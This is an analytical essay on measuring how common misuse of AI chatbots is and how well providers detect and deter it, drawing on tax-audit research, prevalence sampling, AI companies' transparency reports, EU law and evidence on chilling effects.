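A targeted check may do more good if the people who look most suspicious also change their behaviour most. Norway's tax authority has unusually good data on this. *Compliance effects of risk-based tax audits* (Løyland, Raaum and colleagues, 2019) studied about 310,000 people who had claimed large deductions for 2013. The authority audited a random 15,000 of them and used the results to train a model that gives each person a risk score between 0 and 1.

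Auditors corrected about 20% of the returns. Over the next four years, an audited person claimed an average of 6,707 kroner less than they otherwise would have. The reduction was close to zero among people with risk scores below 0.25 and about 18,000 kroner among those above 0.75.

But high-risk people don't seem to be more sensitive to audits. In the two highest of four risk groups, people later claimed about two kroner less for every krone the auditors had corrected, and the differences between the groups could be due to chance. The high-risk people changed more because auditors corrected over 40% of their returns, compared with 5% in the lowest group. Most people whose deductions were in order never learned that anyone had checked them.

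The following year, the authority audited everyone above a high cutoff, about 6,500 people. Løyland and colleagues compared people just above and just below the cutoff and found that the audits reduced deductions by about 20,900 kroner per person over three years, with more than half of the reduction in the first year.

An audit cost about 1,330 kroner. With later payments included, audits paid for themselves at any score above roughly 0.2, but the tax authority had set its cutoffs at 0.82 and 0.92. An AI provider that counts only the violations it catches could make the same mistake and review only the most suspicious accounts, even though warning moderately suspicious users would also prevent violations. But more warnings would also mean more false accusations. The Norwegian sample also excluded the self-employed. In Denmark, deliberate evaders showed no lasting improvement after an audit,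 so the result probably doesn't extend to scam centres.

The Norwegian figures also show that a simple before-and-after comparison of targeted checks would be misleading. Even people outside the random audit claimed 40% less two years later, an average of about 29,600 kroner, down from 49,100.

### How the choice of target changes who gets checked

A targeting system needs criteria, and these can have unintended consequences. Elzayn and colleagues analysed about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits. They estimate that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it doesn't record anyone's race. The estimate is a range because the researchers had to infer race from names and neighbourhoods.

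Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit. To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues needed to know what auditors would have found if they had chosen different people. Targeted audits don't show this, so the researchers used nearly 72,000 random ones. They treated the credit claimants in that sample as a small population whose audit results were known, and simulated different selection rules that each audited 1.45% of claimants.

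| Selection rule | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average unpaid tax per audited return |
|---|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| Largest predicted overclaim of tax credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Largest predicted unpaid tax of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |

The IRS designed its main programme for these audits to find people who wrongly claimed credits. Such errors often concern whether a child counts as the taxpayer's dependant, and they were more common among Black claimants. People who hid large business incomes owed the most, and they were disproportionately not Black. In the simulation, targeting unpaid tax of any kind uncovered more money and reversed the racial gap.

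The IRS kept its audits cheap by looking for wrongly claimed credits. An audit of a claimant with substantial business income cost about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. If the IRS looked for all unpaid tax instead, the share of audits that involve business income would rise from 3% to 93%. By a rough calculation from these figures, it would then find about $29 of unpaid tax per dollar spent on audits, compared with about $178 when it looks for wrongly claimed credits. An agency that tries to find the most money on a small budget could therefore end up auditing the poor unintentionally.

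Random audits revealed a similar mismatch by income. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) uses them to show that people with higher incomes understate their tax more often, yet the IRS had recently audited the lowest earners as often as the highest. The IRS has since begun testing two new selection models and has cut its audits of credit claimants. But according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024*, the agency has not set measurable goals for reducing the racial gap.

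AI providers could run into the same problem with language. Scam messages often contain clumsy English, so a classifier trained on them may flag many honest people who write in a second language while it misses fluent fraudsters. A random sample lets the provider compare each group's share of violations with its share of targeted reviews. If speakers of one language commit 5% of the violations in the random sample but receive 30% of the targeted reviews, the targeting needs correction.

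### Estimating violations among a billion conversations

Suppose a provider handles a billion conversations in a quarter. Reviewers read a random 20,000 and find violations in 10, so the estimated prevalence of violating conversations is 0.05%. Another sample of the same size might have contained 6 or 15. The 95% confidence interval, which accounts for this variation, runs from about 0.024% to 0.092%. Less than 2.5% of samples would contain 10 or more violating conversations if the true rate were below that range, or 10 or fewer if it were above.

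Among a billion conversations, this means roughly 240,000 to 920,000 violations. If the provider caught 100,000 of them, its detection rate is between about 11% (100,000 ÷ 920,000) and 42% (100,000 ÷ 240,000). This range is wide, but without the random sample, the provider couldn't have ruled out a detection rate of 1% or one near 100%.

A larger sample narrows the range slowly. With 200,000 reviews and 100 violations, the detection rate would lie between about 16% and 25%. Ten times as many reviews make the interval for prevalence only about a third as wide.

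The 100,000 caught cases have to be counted in the same unit that reviewers used in the sample. If the provider counts banned accounts while the sample counts conversations, dividing one by the other gives a meaningless result, because one account may contain hundreds of violations. The provider also has to leave out false positives. If 10,000 of the 100,000 cases were mistakes, the range falls to between 10% and 38%.

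The provider can improve on a purely random sample by using its classifier. Suppose the classifier gives a million of the billion conversations a high score, and a tenth of those are violations. Reviewers read 5,000 of the high-scoring conversations and 15,000 of the rest. They find about 500 violations in the first group and six in the second, which scale up to about 100,000 and 400,000. The estimated total is again 500,000, with a range of about 250,000 to 970,000. For the same number of reviews, the provider has found 506 violations instead of 10, and its estimate is almost as precise as the one from the random sample.

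Nearly all the uncertainty comes from those six violations, so the estimate is no more precise. Reading more high-scoring conversations would catch more violators but would barely help the provider learn how much it misses. To learn that, it has to read more of the conversations that look harmless.

A random sample of 20,000 conversations is too small to measure the rarest misuse. If 500 out of a billion conversations sought serious help with a biological weapon, the sample would have about a 1% chance of including one. Finding no violations in the sample shows only that the true rate is probably below 3 in 20,000, which could still mean 150,000 conversations. For misuse this rare and dangerous, a provider has to rely on targeted checks and on people who deliberately try to get past its safeguards.

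### When reviewers make mistakes

Confidence intervals allow for luck in the draw but assume that reviewers judge every conversation correctly. Let s be the share of real violations that reviewers recognise, e the share of harmless conversations they wrongly call violations, and r the share of the sample they mark. The true prevalence is then

(r − e) ÷ (s − e).

In the example, r is 10 in 20,000, or 0.05%. The table shows what this could mean, leaving luck aside.

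| How reviewers perform | True prevalence | Violations in a billion conversations | Detection rate if the provider caught 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 0.05% | 500,000 | 20% |
| Miss half of the violations | 0.10% | 1,000,000 | 10% |
| Wrongly mark 1 in 5,000 harmless conversations | 0.03% | 300,000 | 33% |
| Both | 0.06% | 600,000 | 17% |

If reviewers wrongly marked one in 2,000 harmless conversations as violations, they would mark ten in the sample by mistake, and the sample would be no evidence of any violations. When violations are this rare, reviewers who are right about 99.95% of harmless conversations can still produce a useless estimate.

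False alarms are easy to correct, since the provider only has to show the ten marked conversations to a second reviewer. Missed violations are harder to find because they could be anywhere among the other 19,990. The provider can mix known violations into the reviewers' queue and see how many they recognise, or have two people read the whole sample independently. If the first finds ten real violations, the second finds nine, and six are the same, the total is probably about 10 × 9 ÷ 6 = 15. This assumes that the two overlook different things, so the estimate will be too low if some disguises fool both of them.

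Random audits of 2014 to 2016 tax returns found that individuals understated their taxes by $145 billion a year, but the estimate rose to $278 billion after the IRS adjusted for what its examiners had probably missed. The IRS can't audit the same person twice, so it compares examiners who check similar returns and assumes that those who find less are overlooking something. GAO points out that this adjustment is too low if every examiner misses the same kind of violation, and too high if some examiners report violations that didn't happen.

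What reviewers find also depends on their expertise. When two groups of IRS examiners separately assessed returns with incomes above $30 million, specialists in wealthy taxpayers generally identified different potential problems from the examiners who usually do research audits. A general reviewer at an AI company might similarly miss a dangerous chemistry question that a chemist would spot, so the company should test reviewers separately on each kind of misuse.

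### How YouTube and Meta measure prevalence

Social media companies have sampled this way for years. Every quarter, YouTube estimates its "violative view rate", the share of views that go to videos that break its rules. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, the company takes a sample of views, sends the videos to reviewers and combines their decisions. The estimate excludes spam. Google hired Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to assess the method. Analysis Group's *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology* (2021) reports that he called it "thoroughly sensible".

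Meta has used a similar method for Facebook and Instagram, where reviewers label samples of the posts people see. For some kinds of violation, it samples more heavily from posts that are likely to break the rules, then adjusts its estimates for the uneven sampling. For very rare violations, such as terrorist propaganda, it has published only an upper limit on how common they are.

Both companies sample views to learn how often people see harmful content, so a video with a million views counts a million times as much as a video with one. A chatbot conversation usually has only one reader, but that reader can send a phishing message from it to thousands of people. The share of conversations that contain violations is therefore a poor measure of harm unless the provider also records how serious each violation is.

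A provider also has to decide whether to count conversations, accounts, or both. Suppose one account holds 400 violating conversations and 100 other accounts hold one each. Banning the first account would address 80% of the violating conversations but only about 1% of the violating accounts, so a provider that wants to compare deterrence with detection needs both counts.

Prevalence also changes when the rules do. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* notes that stricter rules on online gambling content slightly raised the violative view rate in early 2025, though users hadn't necessarily behaved any worse. When an AI provider changes its usage policy, it could have reviewers judge the same sample under both the old and new rules to separate the effect of the new rules from any change in behaviour.

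### Measuring misuse without reading every conversation

YouTube's reviewers mostly watch published videos, but conversations with a chatbot are private. In the example, 19,990 of the 20,000 conversations that reviewers read contain no violation. Those users never notice the review, but strangers may have read about their illnesses or marriages.

AI can do much of this reading instead. In December 2024 Anthropic described a system called Clio, in which an AI model summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details. The system groups similar summaries, has the model describe each group, and discards groups with too few people or conversations. Staff see the descriptions rather than the conversations.

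A system like this can reveal kinds of misuse that nobody thought to look for. Anthropic said Clio had helped it find a network of accounts that produced spam to manipulate search engines. None of the conversations broke the rules on its own, so a reviewer who drew one at random would probably have passed it. The provider can also look for groups that look harmful even though its classifier has flagged almost none of their conversations. Targeted checks are probably missing misuse in those groups.

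The privacy protections also limit what such a system can measure. A lone user with a dangerous project belongs to no large group, so the system may discard the case that matters most. A summary can also repeat a user's cover story, such as a claim that a scam script is for a film. Google researchers later proposed a system called Urania that offers differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one user's data can affect the results. It adds random noise to do this, which makes small groups even harder to see.

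To estimate prevalence, a provider could have an AI model search a much larger random sample and ask people to read only the conversations it flags. Suppose the model reads a million random conversations, 500 of which contain violations. If it recognises 80% of the violations and wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless conversations, human reviewers will have about 400 violations and 100 harmless conversations to sort. After correcting for the 20% of violations the model missed, the provider would estimate a prevalence of 0.05%, with a range of about 0.045% to 0.055%. Its staff would have read about 100 harmless conversations, compared with 19,990 if they had read a random sample of 20,000 themselves.

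That precision depends on knowing that the model recognises 80% of violations. If it recognises only half, 400 confirmed violations imply a prevalence of 0.08%, well outside the stated range. To check the rate, people still have to read some random conversations that the model classified as harmless. The provider could ask users for permission to review these, but people who run scams are unlikely to agree, and their conversations are the ones the model is most likely to misclassify.

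## What providers' transparency reports show and leave out

A provider that samples conversations at random could publish how common violations are and what share of them it catches. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives these figures on its transparency page. Both mainly count their own actions, such as closing accounts and reporting users to the authorities. Readers can't easily infer from these counts how much misuse takes place.

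### Anthropic's ban figures

Anthropic publishes enforcement totals every six months. The table combines Anthropic's (2025) figures for late 2024 with those from its three later updates. The percentages are calculated from the totals.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of bans appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
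| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose nearly eightfold and overturned bans almost 25-fold. It is tempting to conclude that misuse exploded, or that Anthropic got much better at catching it. But the number of bans depends on several things at once:

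bans = A · v · d · b + W.

Here A is the number of accounts, v the share of accounts that break the rules, d the detection rate, b the share of caught violators whom the provider bans rather than warns, and W the number of wrongful bans. Successful deterrence lowers v, but the total number of bans can still rise if any of the other quantities grows enough. Anthropic publishes that total, along with appeals data that give some indication of W.

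The bans also enforce rules that go beyond misuse. When Anthropic (2025) explained its figures for the first half of 2025, it mentioned only violations of its Usage Policy. Six months later, Anthropic (2026) added breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported countries, though it may have counted such bans all along. The new wording can't explain the eightfold rise, because it applies to both periods being compared. A sweep of accounts from unsupported countries could explain it, but Anthropic doesn't break the total down by reason.

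Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, 2 million of which misuse its models. It catches and bans 10% of those, and six months later it reports eight times as many bans. Any of the following could explain the increase.

| What changed | Bans | Accounts misusing the models | Misusing accounts not caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200,000 | 2 million | 1.8 million |
| Misuse grows eightfold | 1.6 million | 16 million | 14.4 million |
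| Detection rises to 80% | 1.6 million | 2 million | 0.4 million |
| The service doubles in size and detection rises to 40% | 1.6 million | 4 million | 2.4 million |
| The provider also closes 1.4 million accounts in unsupported countries | 1.6 million | 2 million | 1.8 million |
| A faulty classifier closes 1.4 million legitimate accounts | 1.6 million | 2 million | 1.8 million |
| Deterrence halves misuse, detection rises to 40%, and the provider closes 1.2 million accounts in unsupported countries | 1.6 million | 1 million | 0.6 million |

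People who open new accounts after a ban inflate the total further, because it counts accounts rather than people. If 1,000 scammers each lose an account every week and replace it, they add 26,000 bans in half a year. Faster detection would produce more bans even if the number of scammers stayed the same.

Anthropic's child-safety figures are more detailed, but they still don't show why the numbers rose. In the first half of 2025, the company reported 613 pieces of content to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) and said it looked for known images by hash-matching. In the next half-year it reported 5,005, and its description of its methods now included classifiers, which can find images nobody has catalogued. Classifiers explain only part of the increase by the first half of 2026, when hash-matching accounted for 12,614 of the company's 15,079 reports and the classifier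 for 2,018 (Anthropic, 2026). Hash-matching alone produced about 20 times as many reports as the total a year earlier. The units differ slightly, since the earlier figures count pieces of content, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. More users, more uploaded images or a longer list of known images might explain it.

### What appeals reveal about mistakes

The share of banned users who appealed barely changed when bans rose eightfold. If most of the additional bans had hit people who relied on their accounts, that share would probably have risen. The steady rate is weak evidence that many of the new bans hit people who had little to lose or accounts that software had created in bulk.

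But the share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, become more willing to correct them, or reversed one large batch of bans after finding a fault. The comparison is also slightly inexact because the company may decide an appeal in a later half-year than when it closed the account.

The 42,000 overturned bans amount to 0.37% of all bans in the first half of 2026. This is a poor estimate of the error rate, since more than 96% of banned users didn't appeal. It is probably too low, because some innocent users never see the notice, give up, or open another account. If the users who didn't appeal had been innocent as often as those who did, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrong. That is probably too high, because someone who knows the ban was justified has less reason to appeal.

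Anthropic could narrow this range cheaply by having a second reviewer check 1,000 randomly chosen bans. If 30 were mistakes, the true error rate would lie between about 2% and 4.3%, or roughly 230,000 to 490,000 of the 11.4 million.

### What OpenAI publishes

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page has no total for bans or appeals. For the first half of 2026, it lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC, more than eight times Anthropic's number. OpenAI says it may send several reports about the same user or image and that the count includes follow-up reports, so the number of people involved is unknown.

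The page also lists 794 government requests for user data in those six months. In the previous half-year, OpenAI received 309 requests, 10 of them emergency requests, and disclosed data for one of those 10. These figures count requests from authorities to OpenAI, so they exclude cases that OpenAI itself referred to police.

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 law enforcement referrals in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company didn't break this number down by country or type of threat, or say how many referrals led to arrests. OpenAI also gave no figure for an earlier quarter. Even with one, a rise would be hard to interpret, because it could reflect more danger, better detection or the looser referral criteria OpenAI had adopted by February 2026.

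OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news stories. One concerned a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's justice ministry. According to the story, the authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that investigators received only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. The dates imply an arrest around 20 June, so this referral can't be one of the 200 from the third quarter. The case shows that a referral can lead to police action, but not how often those 200 did.

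OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, with the first, due in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026. It has promised anonymised examples, an explanation of how its safeguards work and "relevant data", but hasn't listed the measurements it will include. The same announcement said that ChatGPT would soon be able to end conversations in which someone fixates on violence, and that OpenAI might temporarily pause the account if this happened repeatedly. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no counts of ended chats, paused accounts or bans. Those counts would matter for deterrence because a user whose account is only paused can return and either repeat the behaviour or stop.

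OpenAI's threat reports add detail about individual groups but often leave out basic numbers. When OpenAI exposed the fake think tank and its "sovereignty" index in August 2026, it introduced the case by saying it had banned "a cluster" of accounts.

OpenAI has been more forthcoming about the accuracy of one detector. On 16 November 2026 it released a classifier that looks for child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects the classifier to flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. If, for example, the existing tool flagged 1,000 images, 100 of them abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100, raising the share of correct flags from 10% to about 19%.

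Outside companies also tested the classifier. Reviewers at fal, which hosts AI models, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. Another tester, SafetyKit, found that the classifier caught 90% of drawings and animations that sexualise children. The first figure measures how often a flag is right, and the second measures how much of one kind of material the classifier finds. A provider needs both to judge a detector, and OpenAI's release is evidence that companies can publish such figures even for a very sensitive subject.

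### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other large companies' regular reports are mostly about older products. Google's *EU DSA Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, but not Gemini. Meta's prevalence estimates cover posts on Facebook and Instagram, not what people ask its AI assistant. Microsoft's yearly Responsible AI Transparency Report mainly explains how the company tests and governs its AI systems.

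xAI makes the chatbot Grok and offers it on the social network X. In its European transparency report, X explains how it enforces the network's own rules. Software flags posts, and depending on how accurate it has been in the past, either acts alone or passes them to a human reviewer. X trains its model for spotting abuse on violations it has already detected, so the model is likely to inherit the gaps in earlier enforcement.

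### What the law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates how online services handle illegal content and content that breaks their own rules, and it requires the services it covers to publish regular reports. According to the European Commission, these reports include the number of items taken down and the error rate of automated moderation, and online platforms must also report how many users they suspended for misusing the service. According to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*, the EU's standard template also includes the number of user complaints, reversed decisions, and moderators employed.

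The template has a sheet titled "appeals and recidivism", and the law's rule on repeat offenders concerns suspending people who frequently post clearly illegal content. To study deterrence, researchers would need the share of warned users who break the rules again, which a count of those suspensions doesn't provide.

The template fits chatbots awkwardly, and Anthropic says in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) that the format isn't always suitable for a service like Claude.ai. The report covers only the Claude.ai features that fall under the DSA, from May to December 2025. OpenAI reported on ChatGPT as a whole, along with its search function, its catalogue of custom chatbots, its developer forum and the video generator Sora. The two companies' totals are hard to compare because they cover different kinds of service over different periods.

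Some of OpenAI's counting rules also obscure which penalties it applied. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company records warnings as suspensions, so readers who want to know whether warnings work can't separate them from actual suspensions in the published totals. If OpenAI removes an item and also closes the account, it counts two actions.

The times OpenAI reports also need careful interpretation. For a broad category of violations, it takes the median time for each subcategory and then the median of those figures, regardless of how many cases each contains. If 1,000 cases in one subcategory typically took one hour, ten in another took 20 hours, and five in a third took 40, the category's published time would be 20 hours, although nearly all cases took about one hour.

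Outsiders will soon be able to check more of this. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot to fall under the DSA's strictest rules. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (2026) puts ChatGPT's search function at about 159 million. By January 2027, OpenAI must comply with additional duties, including a yearly independent audit and reports every six months instead of once a year. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide revenue.

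OpenAI will also have to assess the risks its service poses to society, annually and before it launches features that could greatly change those risks. It must give approved researchers access to data for studying them, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026). These researchers could estimate how often people obtain illegal content through ChatGPT, which would be the first such measurement by outsiders. But the DSA doesn't require OpenAI itself to publish a prevalence estimate or a detection rate.

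Two American state laws on advanced AI barely cover everyday misuse. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An attack that kills eight people, as in Tumbler Ridge, would normally fall below that threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. Both laws could cover someone who uses a model to build a biological weapon, but neither requires a company to count the scammers it bans, the stalkers it warns or the appeals it grants.

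### A more informative report

A useful report would let readers tell whether misuse had fallen and narrow down the reasons. The table uses invented figures to show what a provider could publish for one half-year.

| Field | Example entry | Would it help violators? |
|---|---|---|
| Active accounts | 50 million | No |
| Prevalence | 1.0% of accounts contain misuse (95% interval 0.94–1.06%) | No |
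| Detection rate | 30% (28–32%) | It could reassure people who had expected a higher rate |
| Penalties for misuse | 110,000 accounts warned, 40,000 banned | No |
| Reasons for bans | Misuse 40,000; unsupported countries 300,000; fake sign-ups 60,000 | Not if the categories are broad |
| Repeat violations | 14% of warned users caught again within six months | Hardly |
| Returning users | At least 12,000 of the 40,000 banned for misuse opened another account | A little; the method of recognising them would help much more |
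| Time to action | Half of penalties came within 9 days of the first violation, and nine tenths within 60 | Yes, especially if split by type of misuse |
| Error rate | 3% of bans were wrong (2–4%) | No |

In this example, the provider banned 400,000 accounts, but only a tenth of them for misuse. A report that gave only the total would make enforcement against misuse look ten times as active as it was.

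The prevalence estimate comes from a random sample of 100,000 accounts. Both this estimate and the detection rate are based on accounts, so a provider that also wanted to give rates for conversations would need to report those separately.

Providers should measure time to action from the first violation, not from the first flag. The Iranian operation that placed articles under invented names had been publishing for about 15 months when OpenAI announced its bans. If reviewers had closed the accounts an hour after the first flag, the time measured from the flag would have been one hour. A provider often learns when the violations began only by reviewing the account after catching the violator, and it never learns this for violators it misses. The published time is therefore likely to be too short.

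The error rate should come from a second review of randomly chosen bans. The provider should also publish the outcome of appeals and how long people waited for an answer.

Repeat violations are the simplest measure of what happens after a warning. Under the newest penalties, in place since November, someone who tries to find child sexual abuse material in OpenAI's ChatGPT may see a warning, lose the conversation and have to wait 24 hours before using the service again. Newsroom America reports that repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure and a report to the authorities. OpenAI could publish how many people reach each stage. Without a comparison group, though, a low repeat rate wouldn't show that the penalties worked, because most people might have stopped anyway.

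### Telling the causes apart

The benefit of such a report becomes clearer in the second half-year. Suppose the provider still has 50 million accounts, but prevalence falls from 1.0% to 0.6% and the detection rate rises from 30% to 50%. The provider catches 150,000 violators in both periods (500,000 × 30% and 300,000 × 50%). Someone who saw only this number would think nothing had changed, even though 200,000 fewer accounts were misusing the models.

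The other fields limit how much of that fall each cause can explain. Of the 40,000 people banned for misuse in the first period, at least 12,000 came back, so bans kept at most 28,000 off the service. Of the 110,000 who received a warning, at most 94,600 stopped. Together, bans and warnings can explain at most about 123,000 of the 200,000. At least 77,000 accounts must have stopped, or never started, for some other reason. Given sampling error, the true fall could be as small as about 160,000, which would still leave nearly 40,000 unexplained.

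General deterrence could explain the remainder. People may also have moved to another service, lost interest, given up after too many refusals, or found disguises that fool the reviewers. The calculation also assumes that each violator has one account, so a few people with thousands of accounts could distort the result. The report would show that the provider's direct action against individuals couldn't be the whole explanation, but it wouldn't prove that the remaining people were afraid of being caught. The totals that Anthropic and OpenAI publish now don't allow this calculation.

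### What to hold back

Most of these fields would not help a violator, but breakdowns carry more risk. Fraudsters could use separate detection rates for phishing and romance scams to choose between them. Times broken down by type of misuse would help a newcomer plan how often to replace accounts. An established scam centre can already work this out from the accounts it has lost.

A provider can reduce the risk by grouping similar violations, giving times in broad ranges and waiting a few months to publish. Auditors can test its detection methods without making them public. They could also see the detection rate for each kind of misuse and publicly confirm only that the provider had measured these rates properly.

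## What visible enforcement costs legitimate users

Because legitimate users greatly outnumber violators, a detector that correctly clears 99.5% of legitimate users can still flag far more of them than violators. Some of those flags lead to wrongful warnings and bans. Visible enforcement may also discourage people from having lawful conversations, and researchers who test AI models for weaknesses risk losing the accounts they need for their work.

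### Why most flags are wrong

A provider might have 100 million accounts, of which 0.1%, or 100,000, violate the usage policy. If its detector catches 90% of the violators and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else, it produces 90,000 correct flags and about 500,000 wrong ones, so only 15% of flags are correct. If the provider banned every flagged account, it would ban more than five legitimate users for each violator.

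A second review changes this a great deal. In the second row of the table, human reviewers confirm 95% of the flagged violators and wrongly confirm 4% of the flagged legitimate users.

| What the provider does | Violators banned | Legitimate users banned | Share of bans that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans every flagged account | 90,000 | 500,000 | 15% |
| Bans only after review | 85,500 | 20,000 | 81% |
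| Bans after review, but reviewers wrongly confirm 20% | 85,500 | 100,000 | 46% |
| Bans after review, once deterrence has halved the number of violators | 42,750 | 20,000 | 68% |

The review spares 480,000 innocent people but also lets 4,500 violators go. At ten minutes a case, it would take about 55 people working full-time for a year.

Reviewers catch fewer of the detector's mistakes when the same things mislead both. A classifier may flag a bomb scene from a thriller, and a tired reviewer with 40 more cases to read may also find it alarming. In the third row, where this happens, wrongful bans outnumber correct ones.

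The last row shows a drawback of deterrence. When fear of enforcement keeps half of the violators away, the detector still flags just as many innocent people by mistake, so they make up a larger share of those banned. A provider that succeeds in deterring misuse should therefore require stronger evidence before it bans anyone.

False flags also add up over time. If the detector checked everyone monthly and its errors fell at random, it would wrongly flag about 5.8% of legitimate users at least once within a year (1 − 0.995¹²). More likely, it would wrongly flag fewer people but flag some of them repeatedly, such as crime writers, nurses who ask about overdoses, and security researchers.

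### Lawful activity that people avoid

Legal scholars call it a chilling effect when people give up something lawful because they fear the consequences. In June 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting internet data through a programme called PRISM. In the best-known measurement of a chilling effect, *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) examined whether people then read less about terrorism on Wikipedia.

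Penney took 48 articles that matched terms the Department of Homeland Security associates with terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and followed their traffic from January 2012 to August 2014. Average views fell from 2.78 million a month before the disclosures to 2.25 million after them. Because traffic might have been changing anyway, Penney then fitted a model that separates a sudden drop from a gradual trend:

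views = β₀ + β₁ · t + β₂ · A + β₃ · m + error.

The variable t is the number of months since the study began, A is 0 before the disclosures and 1 afterwards, and m is the number of months since the disclosures. The coefficient β₂ is the sudden change, and β₃ is the change in the monthly trend.

The sudden drop was over 30%, or about 24% without the article on Hamas, whose traffic had soared during two conflicts in Gaza. Whether the effect appears to have lasted depends on whether that article is included. The later trend did not clearly change with the article included, but without it, views went from growing by about 41,000 a month to shrinking by 26,000 a month.

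Views of English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by about 15% at that point, so Penney attributes roughly ten percentage points of the drop to something specific to these articles. An earlier study by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that Google searches for sensitive terms fell by 5%.

The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praises the care Penney took but points out that the article data covered only desktop computers, while readers were moving to phones. That shift could produce a gradual decline in the data even if no reader was afraid. Xie, Johnson and Gomez (2019), in *Detecting and Gauging Impact on Wikipedia Page Views*, add that before-and-after comparisons become less trustworthy the longer they run, because holidays, news and other changes accumulate.

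Penney's best answer to both objections is a comparison group. Views of the 30 most privacy-sensitive articles dropped by about 26%, while views of 25 articles about domestic security agencies changed little, although a shift to phones should have affected both groups. The evidence for a sudden drop is therefore fairly convincing, but the evidence for a lasting decline is much less so. Penney also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was watching. The average was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), so most topics worried people only mildly.

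More recent evidence supports the idea that knowing one is being watched can itself cause self-censorship. In an experiment with a representative sample, Festic, Buchi and colleagues found this effect in people who became aware of data collection, and saw no sign that it differed between social groups.

The evidence on AI users is thinner and partly indirect. In *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) surveyed 245 people in Korea who shared a chatbot subscription and interviewed 36. Users avoided topics, toned down their wording or deleted chats because someone else on the account might read them. Those other people were relatives, friends and colleagues, whose opinions may matter more to users than the opinion of an unknown reviewer at OpenAI.

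*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) examines women's use of chatbots for questions about sexual and reproductive health. The women worried about surveillance and criminal charges but used chatbots anyway, and some preferred them to health professionals. All of them were already users, so the study can't show how many women the same worries kept away. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You*, Christakis (2026) argues that uncertainty about confidentiality makes some users censor themselves and others reveal too much, but doesn't measure either effect.

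Many users may not know enough about who can see their chats to be afraid. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey*, only 25% of respondents knew that the police can subpoena AI chats. According to PPC Land (2026), the company questioned 1,944 American adults in June 2026, and a third of the AI users among them had told a chatbot something they kept from people close to them. DuckDuckGo markets itself on privacy, so it has an interest in alarming results. If the figures are roughly right, this lack of awareness limits both the deterrence of misuse and the chilling of legitimate use. A provider that makes its enforcement more visible should expect both to grow.

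Because legitimate users far outnumber violators, discouraging a small share of them could affect more people than deterring a large share of violators. In the example above, a prominent notice might deter 50,000 of the 100,000 violators but also put one in 500 legitimate users, or 200,000 people, off a conversation they would have found useful. Stopping 50,000 frauds would easily justify 200,000 unasked questions about the history of explosives, but it might not justify 200,000 people deciding not to mention suicidal thoughts.

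A provider could measure whether the notice discourages lawful questions by showing it to a random half of its ordinary users and comparing how often each half asks about illness, sex, drugs or the law. If it does, a narrower notice might do better, such as one that describes what the provider looks for and states that discussing violence or self-harm is allowed.

### Researchers who break the rules to test them

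Someone testing whether a model will explain how to make a weapon types the same requests as someone who wants the weapon. The conversation may contain nothing that distinguishes them, so strict enforcement also threatens the people who find a provider's weaknesses for free.

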